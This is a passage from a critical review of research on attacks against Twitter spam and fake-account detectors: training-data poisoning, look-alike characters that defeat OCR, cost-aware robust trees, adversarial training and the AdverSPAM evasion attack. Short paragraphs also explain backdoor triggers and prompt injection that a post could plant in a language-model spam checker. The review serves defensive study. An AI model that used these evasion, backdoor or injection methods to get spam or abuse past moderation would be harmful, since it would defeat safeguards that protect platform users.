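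Later evidence also supports the choice to look for simple tricks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a commercial phishing-website detector. Among 4,600 pages that the detector was uncertain about, researchers found 100 that attackers had disguised by cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than by using the optimisation methods common in research.

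### Comparison with the NIST taxonomy

The current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, like the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues. NIST (2019) published an early draft in October 2019, three months after Imam and Vassilakis's survey of Twitter attacks appeared in *Robotics*, so they could not have used it.

The 2025 edition treats predictive AI, which includes spam classifiers, separately from generative AI. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by timing, goal, knowledge and capability. The goals are again integrity, availability and privacy. The main improvement for spam detection is the detail on capability, where they distinguish control over training data, test data, the model and its source code from the ability to send queries and from limits on the attacker's control of labels.

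The following comparison shows the closest match for each of the 2019 types.

| 2019 type | Closest match in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Poisoning (integrity) | Targeted poisoning, usually without control of labels |
| Red herring | Data poisoning, with no separate class |
| Label flipping | Data poisoning with control of labels |
| Poisoning (availability), dictionary | Availability poisoning |
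| Probing | Query access, which is a capability |
| Good word | Evasion |
| Reverse engineering | Model extraction, followed by evasion |
| Denial of service | Energy-latency attack |

Vassilev and colleagues call an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker supplies training examples but cannot choose their labels. In their example, malware detection, anyone can submit a file to a shared database, and antivirus software labels it. A spammer who can only post tweets has no control over labels either, so an experimenter who lets this spammer flip labels is testing a stronger attacker.

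Treating probing as a capability also makes sense, because many kinds of attack use it. Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction as a privacy violation and note that it is often a step towards another attack. They report that recent methods can evade classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure would be low for Twitter spam, because these methods rely on every query returning a label or a score. A spammer has to infer the label from whether a tweet disappears, which may take hours or happen for another reason.

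The NIST taxonomy also uses specificity more effectively, to divide poisoning attacks. Availability poisoning makes a model worse on inputs in general, while targeted poisoning changes its output for a few. But the terms do not exactly match those of email research. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as any interference that makes a model produce the output the attacker wants. An attack that causes a filter to block one competitor's bid violates integrity by this definition, although Nelson and colleagues counted it as an availability attack. Results from the two schemes are comparable only if the experimenter also reports which error rate changed.

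The newer taxonomy supports the older one in two respects. It recognises energy-latency attacks, which use up a model's time or power, and this category covers the part of the image flood that overloads the detector. Vassilev and colleagues also list cases in which people tried to poison a system just by sending it messages. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, and the company took it offline. Vassilev and colleagues still consider poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training.

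Like the 2019 list, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has overlapping categories. They place clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity, and they describe their taxonomy as a starting point.

### Attacks missing from the list

Imam and Vassilakis mention user complaints, bots, paid workers and follower graphs, but they do not base any attack type on these. Their taxonomy also leaves out backdoors and attacks on language models.

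False user reports may be the most serious gap, because they give outsiders some control over labels. If Twitter trains its detector on reports, a group that repeatedly reports a legitimate account can make the detector more likely to flag similar accounts. If Twitter automatically blocks accounts after enough complaints, the group can silence the account without affecting the classifier. Only the first is a training-time attack, so a test would have to examine the two separately.

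In the scenarios, attackers use coordinated accounts only to post more tweets. This is a reasonable simplification for a detector that judges one tweet at a time. But methods such as digital DNA look for similar behaviour across accounts, and an attacker could respond by giving each account a different routine, without having to change any individual tweet. Imam and Vassilakis recognise that campaign detectors may miss individual spammers, and vice versa, and that attackers could exploit this, but they do not develop the idea into a scenario.

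Follower graphs are missing for a similar reason. The good-word scenario allows the spammer to alter the number of followers, which anyone can do by buying some. To change who follows whom, the spammer has to persuade or pay particular accounts, and every new link also changes the features of the account at the other end. Imam and Vassilakis describe graph features as more robust than tweet and account features, and they summarise the attacks on POISED, which depended on controlling accounts within communities. Even so, all ten scenarios work by changing or multiplying tweets. The NIST classes for predictive AI do not single out coordinated accounts or follower graphs either, so an experimenter has to add them for a social network.

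A backdoor is almost the reverse of a red herring. The attacker places an unusual pattern, such as a rare phrase, in training examples labelled as legitimate, and later adds it to spam so that the detector lets the spam through. Performance on all other tweets can stay the same, so ordinary held-out accuracy would not reveal the attack. Researchers had demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers by 2017. Backdoors fit the timing axis badly because the attacker has to control examples both during training and afterwards. Red herring attacks fit it badly too, because they succeed only when the attacker leaves the planted feature out of later spam.

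None of the ten scenarios covers prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that a language model treats as an instruction. Language models used as detectors were not yet an obvious concern in 2019, and a classifier that only counts words, links or followers does not follow instructions. If a platform asks a language model whether a post is spam, a spammer could put an instruction in the post itself. Vassilev and colleagues point out that generative models can also perform predictive tasks, so such a platform needs to consider both the predictive half of the NIST taxonomy and the generative half, which includes prompt injection.

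## Tests of poisoned training data and of spam text in images, 2019–2021

The 2019 taxonomy described attacks without measuring any, but two later works ran experiments on some of them. Kantartopoulos, Pitropakis and colleagues (2020) poisoned the training data of a fake-account classifier in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defences for Fake Twitter Account Detection*. Imam (2021) tested software that reads the text inside images in a doctoral thesis, *Adversary-Aware, Machine Learning-based Detection of Spam in Twitter Hashtags*.

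### Poisoning a fake-account classifier

The classifier was AdaBoost, which here combined up to 50 decision trees with one split each. When AdaBoost trains a new tree, it gives more weight to the examples that the earlier trees got wrong. Each row of data described a tweet by its sender's region, language, and numbers of followers, accounts followed and posts, and by whether it was a retweet. The detector did not use the tweet's text. The team trained it on 80% of the data, and it was 81% accurate on the rest.

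In the relabelling attack, the attacker relabels random fake rows as legitimate. In the new-entries attack, the attacker copies existing rows, gives each copy the name of another account, sets its region to "Unknown", labels it as legitimate and adds it to the data.

The researchers tried both attacks in two settings. In the static setting, the defender trains one detector on the whole dataset. In the dynamic setting, the data arrive in 12 equal chunks, and the defender trains a separate detector on each, as a platform might if it kept retraining on its latest posts. The last column shows the accuracy after the team applied its defence.

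| Attack | Share poisoned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, static | 7% | 81% | 48% | 81% |
| Relabelling, dynamic (average) | 5% | 83% | 44% | 71% |
| New entries, static | 5% | 81% | 38% | 88% |
| New entries, dynamic (average) | 10% | 83% | 67% | 77% |

Kantartopoulos and colleagues report that poisoning reduced accuracy by 13% to 53%, but this range mixes two units. The 53% is the static new-entries loss as a share of the original accuracy (43 ÷ 81), while the 13% appears to be a difference in percentage points (80 − 67). Measured in percentage points, the losses in the table range from 16 to 43.

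The relabelling attacker kept poisoning more data until accuracy fell below 60%, so the results do not show how damage grows with the share of poisoned data. Poisoning 1% of the data was enough in six of the 12 chunks, and in the first it reduced accuracy from 78% to 19%, far below guessing. This is a surprisingly large effect for random changes to so few labels. Random false entries did much less damage in the Weibo simulation, even when they made up almost half of the worker class.

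### A dataset without ordinary users

The data came from *Why We're Sharing 3 Million Russian Troll Tweets*, a 2018 FiveThirtyEight article that released 2,973,371 tweets from 2,848 accounts. Twitter had linked the accounts to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that used false identities to influence American politics. In *Troll Factories*, Linvill and Warren (2018) sorted the English-language accounts into types. Right Trolls and Left Trolls posted about politics, News Feeds mostly linked to genuine local news, Hashtag Gamers played word games, and Fearmongers spread a false story about contaminated turkeys. The release contains no comparison sample of ordinary users.

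Kantartopoulos and colleagues do not explain where their legitimate class came from. Their pseudocode picks a random label from a list of "clean" account types, so they may have counted some of the agency's own categories, such as News Feeds, as legitimate. If so, the detector learned only to distinguish some of the agency's accounts from others.

Twitter's list included a few accounts that may have been genuine. Linvill and Warren set aside 24 that did not seem to be doing the agency's political work. Six of these advertised products or services, and 18 behaved like ordinary people. The 24 accounts had 154,832 tweets, so a random fifth of the data would include about 31,000 of them. The detector reportedly flagged about 40,000 legitimate tweets by mistake, so these accounts' tweets alone could not have made up the legitimate class.

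People ran these accounts for political purposes, and only 4% of the tweets are in the commercial category, so the experiment's target was not spam in the usual sense either. The test may also have been too easy. If the team split the data by tweet, almost every account was in both the training and test sets, because the accounts averaged about 1,000 tweets each. The detector could then recognise accounts it had already seen by their region, language and follower count, which change little from one tweet to the next.

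In *Still Out There*, Im, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2019) also trained a classifier to find Russian trolls, but then applied it to accounts that had mentioned prominent journalists in late 2018. It flagged 3.7% of them, and the researchers found reasonable agreement with human labellers. Poisoning that classifier and repeating the check would better show how the attack affects accounts outside the original list.

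Some of the error rates in the AdaBoost study are also inconsistent with its accuracy figures. Kantartopoulos and colleagues say the unattacked detector caught every malicious tweet, making more than 200,000 correct flags and about 40,000 false ones. Its accuracy would then be at least 83%, even if it had flagged every legitimate tweet. They report 81%, which suggests the detector flagged almost everything, unless some of the numbers are wrong. For the static new-entries attack, they report 50% false negatives, 2% false positives and 38% accuracy. With those error rates, accuracy could not be below 48%, whether the rates are shares of each class or of all tweets.

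Accuracy also varied widely between chunks before any attack, from 37% to 98%. In the chunk with 37% accuracy, adding poisoned entries raised it to 83%. The researchers attribute such swings partly to different proportions of malicious and benign tweets in each chunk. With false positive and false negative rates for every chunk, readers could have separated this effect from that of the poisoning.

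### The nearest-neighbour defence

The team's defence looks for labels that disagree with those of similar examples. For each row in the training data, it finds the five nearest rows by distance between feature values. If at least four of the five (more than 60%) share a label and the row has the other label, the defence counts the row as poisoned. This count determines how many labels the defence changes from legitimate to fake, and the defender then retrains the detector.

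In each setting, the defence recovered an average of between 10 and 50 percentage points of accuracy. But in the dynamic new-entries test it made the poisoned detector worse in four of the 12 chunks, and in one of these accuracy fell from 83% to 31%. One possible reason is that the added entries all had the same region and retweet values, so the nearest neighbours of a poisoned row may often have been other poisoned rows with the same wrong label.

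The defence also changed labels that the attacker had not touched. In the static relabelling test, the attacker altered 7% of the records and the defence relabelled 10%, so at least 3% of the records were changed only by the defence. On a platform, some of these could belong to legitimate users with unusual accounts, and the retrained detector would learn to flag similar users. Kantartopoulos and colleagues do not report the effect of the defence on clean data. That result would be especially useful for the static new-entries test, where accuracy with the defence was seven points higher than before the attack.

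### The attacker's access to the training set

Both attacks are white-box, and they also assume that the attacker can edit the training set directly, which a spammer can't do by posting on Twitter. If the experiment used the full release, relabelling 7% of the training rows meant changing about 166,000 labels. To do that, an attacker would need access to the defender's database or control over the people who label the data.

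The new-entries attack is somewhat closer to what a spammer could do, because a platform may collect tweets from the spammer's accounts. But the spammer would need to get around 150,000 tweets into the data, and the platform would have to label them all as legitimate. The site administrators in the Weibo simulation had a more realistic way to poison the data, because they supplied the labels.

The AdaBoost experiment is therefore most relevant to attacks by a dishonest insider or through a compromised data supplier. Even there, the uncertainty about the legitimate class makes its figures a poor guide to the likely damage. It is also unclear from the study whether the researchers set the test data aside before adding the poison.

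### From an image to words

Imam studied the campaigns behind many of the examples in the 2019 taxonomy. These campaigns advertised health products under Arabic hashtags, and some of their tweets came from hijacked accounts that were old but had posted very little. Imam added this mismatch between age and activity as a new feature, which improved most of the classifiers tested by more than 10%. A spammer would need to post a great deal to hide the mismatch in an account several years old, although one hijacked account already had more than 49,000 tweets.

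The campaigns also put their advertisements in images, sometimes with misspelt words. To check such text, a detector first has to extract it by optical character recognition (OCR). Imam's system did this in three steps:

1. A network called PixelLink decides which pixels belong to text and which neighbouring pixels belong together. It then draws a box around each piece of text.
2. A second network reads each box from left to right in narrow columns and estimates which character each column shows. It merges repeated characters and removes blanks, so the sequence b, b, blank, u, y, y becomes "buy".
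3. A classifier checks the words against a blacklist of spam words and a whitelist of harmless ones. It saves words that are on neither list for a security analyst to examine.

A mistake in either of the first two steps can keep a spam word from reaching the classifier. To reduce such mistakes, Imam collected 300 images from Twitter and used 200 of them to train PixelLink further. The F-measure for finding text rose from 0.71 to 0.73 on 50 test images. An earlier switch to a newer general dataset had raised it more, from 0.62 to 0.71.

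Imam calls the extra training "adversarial training". That term usually means training a model on examples altered to fool it, but Imam used images as spammers had posted them. The images contained difficult backgrounds and scattered text, but nobody had tested whether spammers used these features to defeat a detector. The small gain therefore shows the benefit of training on Twitter images more than any resistance to attack.

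Reading the words was harder than finding them. Imam's system read 57% of English words correctly, compared with 51% for Google Cloud Vision and 24% for OCR.space. In Arabic the figures were 46%, 33% and 21%. Its lead over Google was 13 words out of 102 in Arabic but only three out of 49 in English. When one model read both languages, its score fell to 31%, partly because it confused some Arabic letters with similar-looking English ones.

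A blacklist can easily miss a spam image if the recogniser misreads its only blacklisted word. The recogniser read 46% of Arabic words correctly, so this would happen often even without an attack. Imam did not measure how many spam images the complete system caught.

### Characters replaced by look-alikes

For a second experiment, Imam generated images that contained altered English words. A program replaced *a* with @, *i* with !, *l* with 1, *o* with 0 and *s* with $. The attacker needs no access to the detector and only has to guess which words it flags.

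This kind of alteration can work by making the OCR system misread the word, as when one system read "C@1ler" as "coiler" with a confidence of 0.85. It can also work when the system reads the symbols correctly, if the text classifier does not recognise the resulting string. Imam describes an earlier test of a different method, which adds carefully calculated noise to an image's pixels. Malena, a detector for images on the Chinese networks Baidu Tieba and Weibo, still detected 196 of 200 images altered in that way.

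In a survey of 220 people, at least 91% recognised the altered words. However, the participants chose from a list of possible answers, which is easier than reading a word without hints.

Imam tested four OCR systems. Tesseract is a widely used open-source program, and Rosetta was Facebook's system for reading text in uploaded images. The other two were versions of a model that straightens text before reading it, one of which distinguished capital letters. The table shows the share of words each system recognised correctly. The figure after each arrow is the share after Imam's spelling correction.

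| OCR system | Unaltered | One character replaced | Two characters replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightening model, ignores capitals | 85% | 72% → 82% | 54% → 69% |
| Straightening model, distinguishes capitals | 100% | 51% → 82% | 26% → 72% |
| Tesseract | 100% | 21% → 72% | 15% → 69% |
| Rosetta | 87% | 72% → 82% | 46% → 69% |

Correction improved every result by at least ten percentage points. The attack lowered scores most for the two systems that had read every unaltered word correctly. But if Imam counted only the original word as correct, a system that accurately transcribed "C@1ler" would have been marked wrong, so some of the apparent reading errors may have been accurate readings of altered text. The test also seems to have been small. Imam does not give the number of words, but every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of 39.

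### Correcting the recognised text

The correction program first looks for each recognised word in a dictionary. If the word is missing, the program replaces symbols, removes repeated letters and tries swapping letters back. It then uses a spelling corrector, which chooses the candidate *c* that maximises:

P(c) × P(w | c) ÷ P(w)

Here *w* is the word as the OCR system read it. P(c) is how common the candidate is, and P(w | c) is how likely someone who meant *c* is to write *w*. P(w) is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the choice. If no candidate fits, the program labels the word as unknown and saves it for an analyst.

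On a list of 20 common words from spam text messages, Imam's program corrected more replaced characters than five ordinary spelling checkers, the best of which corrected 80%. The comparison favoured the program because its designer knew which replacements the attack would use. A spammer could choose symbols the program does not handle, or brand names missing from its dictionary. Imam preferred correction to adversarial training partly because adversarial training requires the defender to know the attack in advance, but a program with a fixed set of replacements has much the same limitation.

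The final experiment tested the whole process on abusive language rather than spam. Imam took 60 samples from each of two datasets, Wikipedia comments and tweets; the set given as an example had 20 abusive samples. Imam altered only the abusive text, then ran three classifiers on it: BERT, a language model that uses context; Doc2vec, which represents a whole passage as a list of numbers; and logistic regression, which here adds up weights for single words. The table gives the share of abusive samples each classifier detected before the attack, during it and after correction.

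| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35% → 25% → 55% | 60% → 15% → 80% |
| Doc2vec | 65% → 30% → 55% | 75% → 35% → 75% |
| Logistic regression | 80% → 15% → 75% | 85% → 20% → 85% |

The attack clearly reduced detection, and correcting the text restored most or all of it. But there were only 20 abusive samples, so each one accounts for five percentage points. BERT did better on the corrected text than on the unaltered originals, which suggests that small changes in the samples had a large effect. BERT was also at a disadvantage because OCR returns the words of an image out of order. For example, "What the hell are you doing" became "doing what you the are hell". This did not affect logistic regression on single words, which ignores word order.

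The precision figures are less reliable. Each classifier's precision stays the same before and during the attack, although the attack left the harmless samples unchanged. On the Wikipedia comments, logistic regression caught 16 of 20 abusive samples before the attack with a precision of 65%, which implies about nine false alarms. During the attack it caught only three, so with the same nine false alarms its precision should have fallen to 25%.

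Imam also combined BERT, logistic regression and the correction program in a majority vote, which caught 85% of abusive samples in both datasets. The correction program voted "malicious" whenever it found replaced characters or letters repeated more than twice. This rule could cause false positives on a real platform, since 51% of the survey's participants said they had used scrambled text. The experiment could not measure such false positives because none of the harmless samples contained deliberately altered words.

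## Tests that limit what a spammer can change, 2019–2024

Imam generated images with replaced characters that a spammer could have posted. Most simulated attacks instead directly change the numbers a detector reads. This method comes from research on image classifiers, which read the brightness of each pixel, so an attacker can calculate new brightness values and save them as a new image. But a spammer can change an account's reputation score only by posting, deleting, following or buying followers, and each action may change several numbers at once.

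Three teams tried to build these limits into tests on Twitter data. Two trained detectors against the changes they considered most realistic, and the third designed an attack called AdverSPAM.

### Feature space and problem space

A feature-space attack directly changes the numbers given to a detector, while a problem-space attack changes the real object, such as a file or an account, from which the detector then calculates those numbers as usual. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for malware, where a problem-space attack has to produce a file that still works. On a social network, the altered account must be possible under the platform's rules and still deliver its spam.

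Suppose an account has 30 followers and follows 270 others. Its ratio of accounts followed to followers is nine, and its reputation (followers divided by the sum of both counts) is 30 ÷ 300 = 0.1. A feature-space attack could raise the reputation to 0.5 and leave the ratio at nine. No real account can have both values, because a reputation of 0.5 requires as many followers as accounts followed. If a detector labels this combination legitimate, it has missed only an account that could not exist. The simulations with Weibo workers allowed changes of this kind.

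*AdverSPAM* (Concone, Gaglio and colleagues, 2024) discusses the step that such attacks leave out, called the inverse feature-mapping problem. The attacker has to work out how to change the original data to produce the feature values that would get past a detector. There may be no way to do it, or several, some much harder to carry out than others.

Feature-space tests are still useful to a defender. If no change within a given limit gets past the detector, no real account within that limit can either. A successful feature-space attack is weaker evidence, because the attacker may be unable to carry it out with a real account.

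### Decision trees that allow for the attacker's costs

Yang and colleagues had rated features by how much it would cost a spammer to evade them, but they did not use the ratings in training. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019; not the team that measured spam drift) used such ratings to train a detector of spam links. They rated the cost of raising each feature and the cost of lowering it separately, as negligible, low, medium or high. For example, a spammer can easily leave out hashtags, but adding many of them makes the account look suspicious.

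Most of their 25 features describe the redirection chain, the series of addresses that a browser passes through between the link in a tweet and the final page. The researchers rated three changes as high in cost:

- Lowering the average number of domains that share a server with the final pages. The spammer would have to rent more servers from companies that tolerate criminal content, and these are expensive.
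- Raising the number of server addresses for each final page, which also requires more of these servers.
- Shortening the geographical distance that the chain covers. Spammers use hijacked machines wherever they find them, while the chains behind legitimate links usually stay within one or two countries.

The ratings set a range within which the attacker can move each feature *j*:

allowed values = from x_j − l_j to x_j + h_j

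Here l_j and h_j are the largest allowed decrease and increase in feature j, and they are smaller for features that cost the attacker more to change. In one version, the attacker could move a feature by up to 12% of its full range if the cost was negligible, 6% if it was low, 3% if it was medium, and not at all if it was high.

An ordinary decision tree repeatedly picks the feature and threshold that best separate spam from legitimate examples. For each possible threshold, the cost-aware algorithm finds the examples that an attacker could push across it and places each one on the side where it does more damage. It then picks the threshold that works best with the examples placed this way. Trying every combination of sides would take too long, so the algorithm places the examples one at a time.

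Chen and colleagues illustrate this with six examples. The ordinary threshold separates them perfectly, but an attacker can move two of them across it, which reduces accuracy to 67%. Another threshold misclassifies one example even without an attack, but no attacker can move any example across it, so its accuracy stays at 83%.

The team trained the detectors on 295,870 tweets and tested them on 126,802. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of each detector and used an optimisation program to find the smallest weighted change that would get each spam tweet through. The program measured each change as a share of the feature's range, multiplied low-cost changes by two and medium-cost changes by four, and added up the results. It ruled out high-cost changes.

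| Training | Accuracy | False positive rate | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Cost-aware, changes up to 8% | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
| Cost-aware, changes up to 12% | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, changes up to 32% | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |
| Same 3% limit for every feature | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Same 10% limit for every feature | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |

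Chen and colleagues emphasise the 12% version, which made evasion 10.6 times as expensive as ordinary training did. The 8% version looks like a better choice because it made evasion 9.9 times as expensive and wrongly flagged about 1,460 tweets in the test, compared with about 2,900 for the 12% version and 630 for ordinary training. Preparing for larger changes did not always help, since the 32% version was both less accurate and easier to evade.

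The two rows with the same limit for every feature come from an earlier training method. With a 10% limit, that method produced a detector that was harder to evade than any of the 19 cost-aware detectors on all four cost scales the researchers tried. It also flagged almost 12% of legitimate tweets, which would be unacceptable on most platforms. The advantage of cost-aware training is therefore that it loses less accuracy for a given amount of protection. One cost-aware detector was harder to evade than the earlier method's detector with a 3% limit on all four scales, and it had a false positive rate of 2.65%, compared with 5.49% for the earlier method.

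A tenfold increase in the cost of evasion does not show whether the resulting cost is high. An average of 0.106 is equivalent to moving one negligible-cost feature by about 11% of its range, or one low-cost feature by about 5%. The researchers also set the costs by judgement, not from prices, and used the same judgements in both the training and the attack. A spammer with a cheap source of servers would face different costs. The size of the models may also explain part of the difference, because the cost-aware detectors had 150 trees of up to 24 levels and the ordinary one had 30 trees of up to eight.

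The attack was still a feature-space attack. The numbers of countries and continents in a redirection chain were separate features, and the attacker could add a continent without adding a country. Chen and colleagues suggest that a budget for each kind of cost could help keep attacks realistic, but leave this for later work.

### Training against changes that fit the data

Erdemir and colleagues also gave features different limits, but calculated these limits from the data. They used adversarial training, or training on examples altered to fool the detector. In mathematical form, the defender chooses the detector's parameters θ to solve:

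minimise over θ the average of: the maximum, over all allowed changes δ, of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here x is an example, y is its correct label, and the loss measures how wrong the detector's answer is. Ordinary adversarial training allows any change with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and ε is the attacker's budget. Erdemir and colleagues replaced this with:

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

The matrix Ω controls how much of the budget each change uses. In the simplest case, it gives every feature its own weight. The researchers also used the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ records how much the features vary and how strongly they vary together. With this distance, changes that follow the usual relations between features use less of the budget.

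For example, two features might each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Raising both by 1 is a change with an ordinary length of 1.41, and so is raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1. The Mahalanobis distance is 1.05 for the first change and 3.16 for the second, so an attacker limited to a Mahalanobis distance of 2 could make the first change but not the second.

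The team tested this on data from social honeypots, decoy accounts that had attracted spammers on Twitter over seven months. After processing, the data had 41,354 samples with 31 features, such as posts per day and the share of follow links that went both ways. The detector was a neural network. The researchers attacked it with a published method that approximates the detector around one spam example with a simpler model, then changes the features that make the example look most like spam. They limited each change to half the average distance between a spam example and the nearest legitimate one.

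| Training | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered data | Altered spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 94.6% | 17.5% |
| Uniform limits | 0.3 | 92.6% | 58.3% |
| Mahalanobis limits | 0.3 | 91.9% | 69.4% |
| Uniform limits | 0.7 | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Mahalanobis limits | 0.7 | 90.5% | 89.8% |
| Uniform limits | 1 | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| Mahalanobis limits | 1 | 89.7% | 93.3% |

Most of the improvement came from adversarial training itself. At a budget of 1, adversarial training with uniform limits caught 70 percentage points more of the altered spam than ordinary training and lost about four points of accuracy. Mahalanobis limits caught another six points but lost a further 0.8 points of accuracy. At a budget of 0.7, the shape of the limits hardly mattered. A version that calculated Σ from legitimate users alone did slightly worse than uniform limits, although Erdemir and colleagues state that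 the non-uniform versions were better at every budget.

The differences were larger against attacks designed for images. One of these, DeepFool, moves an example towards the nearest part of the detector's boundary until the detector classifies it differently. At a budget of 1, uniform training stopped 53% of DeepFool's examples, while training with limits based on legitimate users stopped 89%. These detectors were only 86–88% accurate on unaltered data, about two to four percentage points lower than the same kinds of detector in the main test, and the researchers do not explain why.

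They also calculated certificates, proofs that no change within a given limit can get a particular spam example past the detector. With uniform limits, they could certify 35% of spam examples for the detector with uniform training and 43% for the one with non-uniform training. With Mahalanobis limits, the shares rose to 80% and 81%. Almost all of this increase came from certifying against a different set of changes, not from the detectors becoming more robust.

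Correlations in the data are also an imperfect guide to what a spammer can do. They show how features vary together across existing users, but a spammer who buys followers can break the usual relation between followers and posts. Two other versions of Ω set looser limits on features that mattered more to the classification. This prepares the detector for changes to its most useful features, whether or not a spammer could realistically make them.

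For malware, the team tested problem-space attacks, including EvadeML, which adds, removes and swaps objects in real PDF files. The detector stopped 11% of these attacks after ordinary training, 87% after uniform adversarial training and 93% after the Mahalanobis version. This is good evidence that training in feature space can protect against changes to real objects. In the Twitter experiment, the researchers altered only feature values, not actual accounts.

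### How AdverSPAM chooses its changes

Concone and colleagues designed an attack that takes into account the relations between features. Their attacker knows which features the detector uses but not its model type or weights. They call this black-box, although the usual term would be grey-box. The attacker trains a surrogate model to imitate the detector and calculates changes that fool the surrogate. The attack depends on those changes also fooling the detector. This is called transfer, and it often happens when the two models have learned similar decision boundaries.

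AdverSPAM works in five steps:

1. The attacker trains a linear surrogate, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results: score(x) = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + β. Suppose that accounts with a score above zero count as genuine.
2. The altered account x̃ must cross this boundary, but by no more than a margin ψ, so that 0 < score(x̃) < ψ. A larger margin makes transfer more likely but requires larger changes.
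3. The attacker finds pairs of features that depend on the same raw data, such as the number of followers. For each pair, the attacker fits a straight line to the values of existing spam accounts. The altered account must stay near that line: |x̃_j − (m × x̃_i + q)| ≤ margin.
4. Among the accounts that meet these conditions, the attacker looks for the one with the smallest value of λ × distance(x̃, x) + (1 − λ) × distance(x̃, p). Here x is the original account and p is the nearest point to x on the far edge of the margin ψ.
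5. The attacker uses the resulting feature values against the unknown detector.

The conditions in the third step may be weaker than they appear. Concone and colleagues define the margin around each line as the square root of the sum of squared errors, so it grows with the number of accounts. The mean squared error was about 0.032. With 1,000 spam accounts, a typical margin would be √32, or about 5.7, which is far wider than the range of any feature (0 to 1). The condition would then restrict only pairs of features that fit a line almost perfectly. Their program may calculate the margin differently, because accounting for shared data did change their results. Even a narrow margin would not guarantee that the account could exist, since reputation and the ratio of accounts followed to followers are related by a curve, not a straight line.

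The weight λ also acts more like a switch than the researchers suggest. Suppose the original account x and the point p are one unit apart, and the altered account lies between them at a distance t from x. With λ = 0.4, the objective is 0.4t + 0.6(1 − t) = 0.6 − 0.2t, which is smallest at t = 1, the point p. The same is true for any λ below 0.5, unless another condition rules out p. Above 0.5, the attack stays as close to the original account as possible. The researchers chose 0.2 for one type of surrogate and 0.4 for the other, which fits their observation that values up to 0.4 gave the best transfer.

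### Twelve detectors and five rival attacks

The dataset contained 10,000 genuine and 1,000 spam Twitter accounts, each with 19 features describing its profile, posts, followers and community. The team balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples between real ones that are close together. Nine out of ten spam accounts in the balanced data were therefore synthetic. The team set aside 4,000 accounts for testing, then trained the surrogates on half of the remaining 16,000 and the target detectors on the other half.

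This order makes the test easier for an attacker. As in the poisoning test of POISED, near-copies of the same example could fall on both sides of the split. The surrogate and the target could also be trained on near-copies of the same accounts, which probably makes their decision boundaries more alike and helps attacks transfer. The attacker also received 8,000 correctly labelled accounts from the same source as the target's data. A real spammer would have to collect such data, for example by creating accounts and seeing which ones the platform blocked.

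The targets were random forests, neural networks, linear and radial SVMs, logistic regression and ridge regression, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The surrogates were linear SVMs and logistic regression models, also in two versions. The team compared AdverSPAM with five other attacks:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the detector's error.
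- DeepFool, which Erdemir's team also used, here continued somewhat beyond the boundary.
- Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for a small change that also makes the detector confident in its wrong answer.
- Cheng's method uses only the surrogate's labels to find a short route across the boundary.
- Peng's method does the same but measures the route by Mahalanobis distance.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is the average false negative rate across the 12 targets. The second is the average distortion, measured as the length of the change in feature space.

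| Attack | Simpler SVM | More complex SVM | Simpler logistic regression | More complex logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdverSPAM | 0.97 / 0.81 | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.74 | 0.98 / 0.70 |
| FGSM | 0.86 / 2.04 | 0.92 / 2.76 | 0.96 / 2.13 | 0.97 / 2.18 |
| DeepFool | 0.95 / 0.57 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 3.25 | 1.00 / 5.70 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.29 / 0.34 | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.91 |
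| Cheng | 0.63 / 0.78 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.96 | 0.70 / 0.85 |
| Peng | 0.38 / 1.14 | 0.02 / 0.44 | 0.20 / 0.57 | 0.36 / 1.02 |

AdverSPAM got almost all spam accounts past the detectors. Random forests resisted it best, but still missed 81–91% of the altered accounts. Six of the 12 target detectors were linear, like the surrogate models, so it is not surprising that the attack transferred well to them.

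DeepFool had a higher average than AdverSPAM with three of the four surrogates, and less distortion with both SVMs. But with logistic regression, DeepFool's changes were more than four times as large as AdverSPAM's. The case for AdverSPAM is therefore its moderate distortion with every surrogate. Concone and colleagues conclude that AdverSPAM beat every rival on 10 of the 12 targets and had the lowest distortion, but their results support neither claim.

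Some of the distortion figures also can't be right. With the simpler SVM, DeepFool's largest change to any single feature averages 0.71, but the reported total length of the change is 0.57, and the total can't be smaller than its largest part. The 5.70 is also doubtful, because a change to 19 features can't be longer than 4.36 if no feature moves by more than 1. AdverSPAM's figures are consistent. Its largest change to one feature averaged between 0.65 and 0.77, more than half of that feature's full range, so its changes were moderate in total but not small.

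The methods of Cheng and Peng did poorly largely because they stop just past the surrogate's boundary, and another detector's boundary may lie slightly further on. AdverSPAM goes further past the surrogate's boundary, so a fairer test of its conditions on related features would have moved all the attacks equally far. AdverSPAM did disturb the correlations between features less than Peng's method did. The average difference between the correlation tables before and after the attack was 0.85 for AdverSPAM and 3.23 for Peng's.

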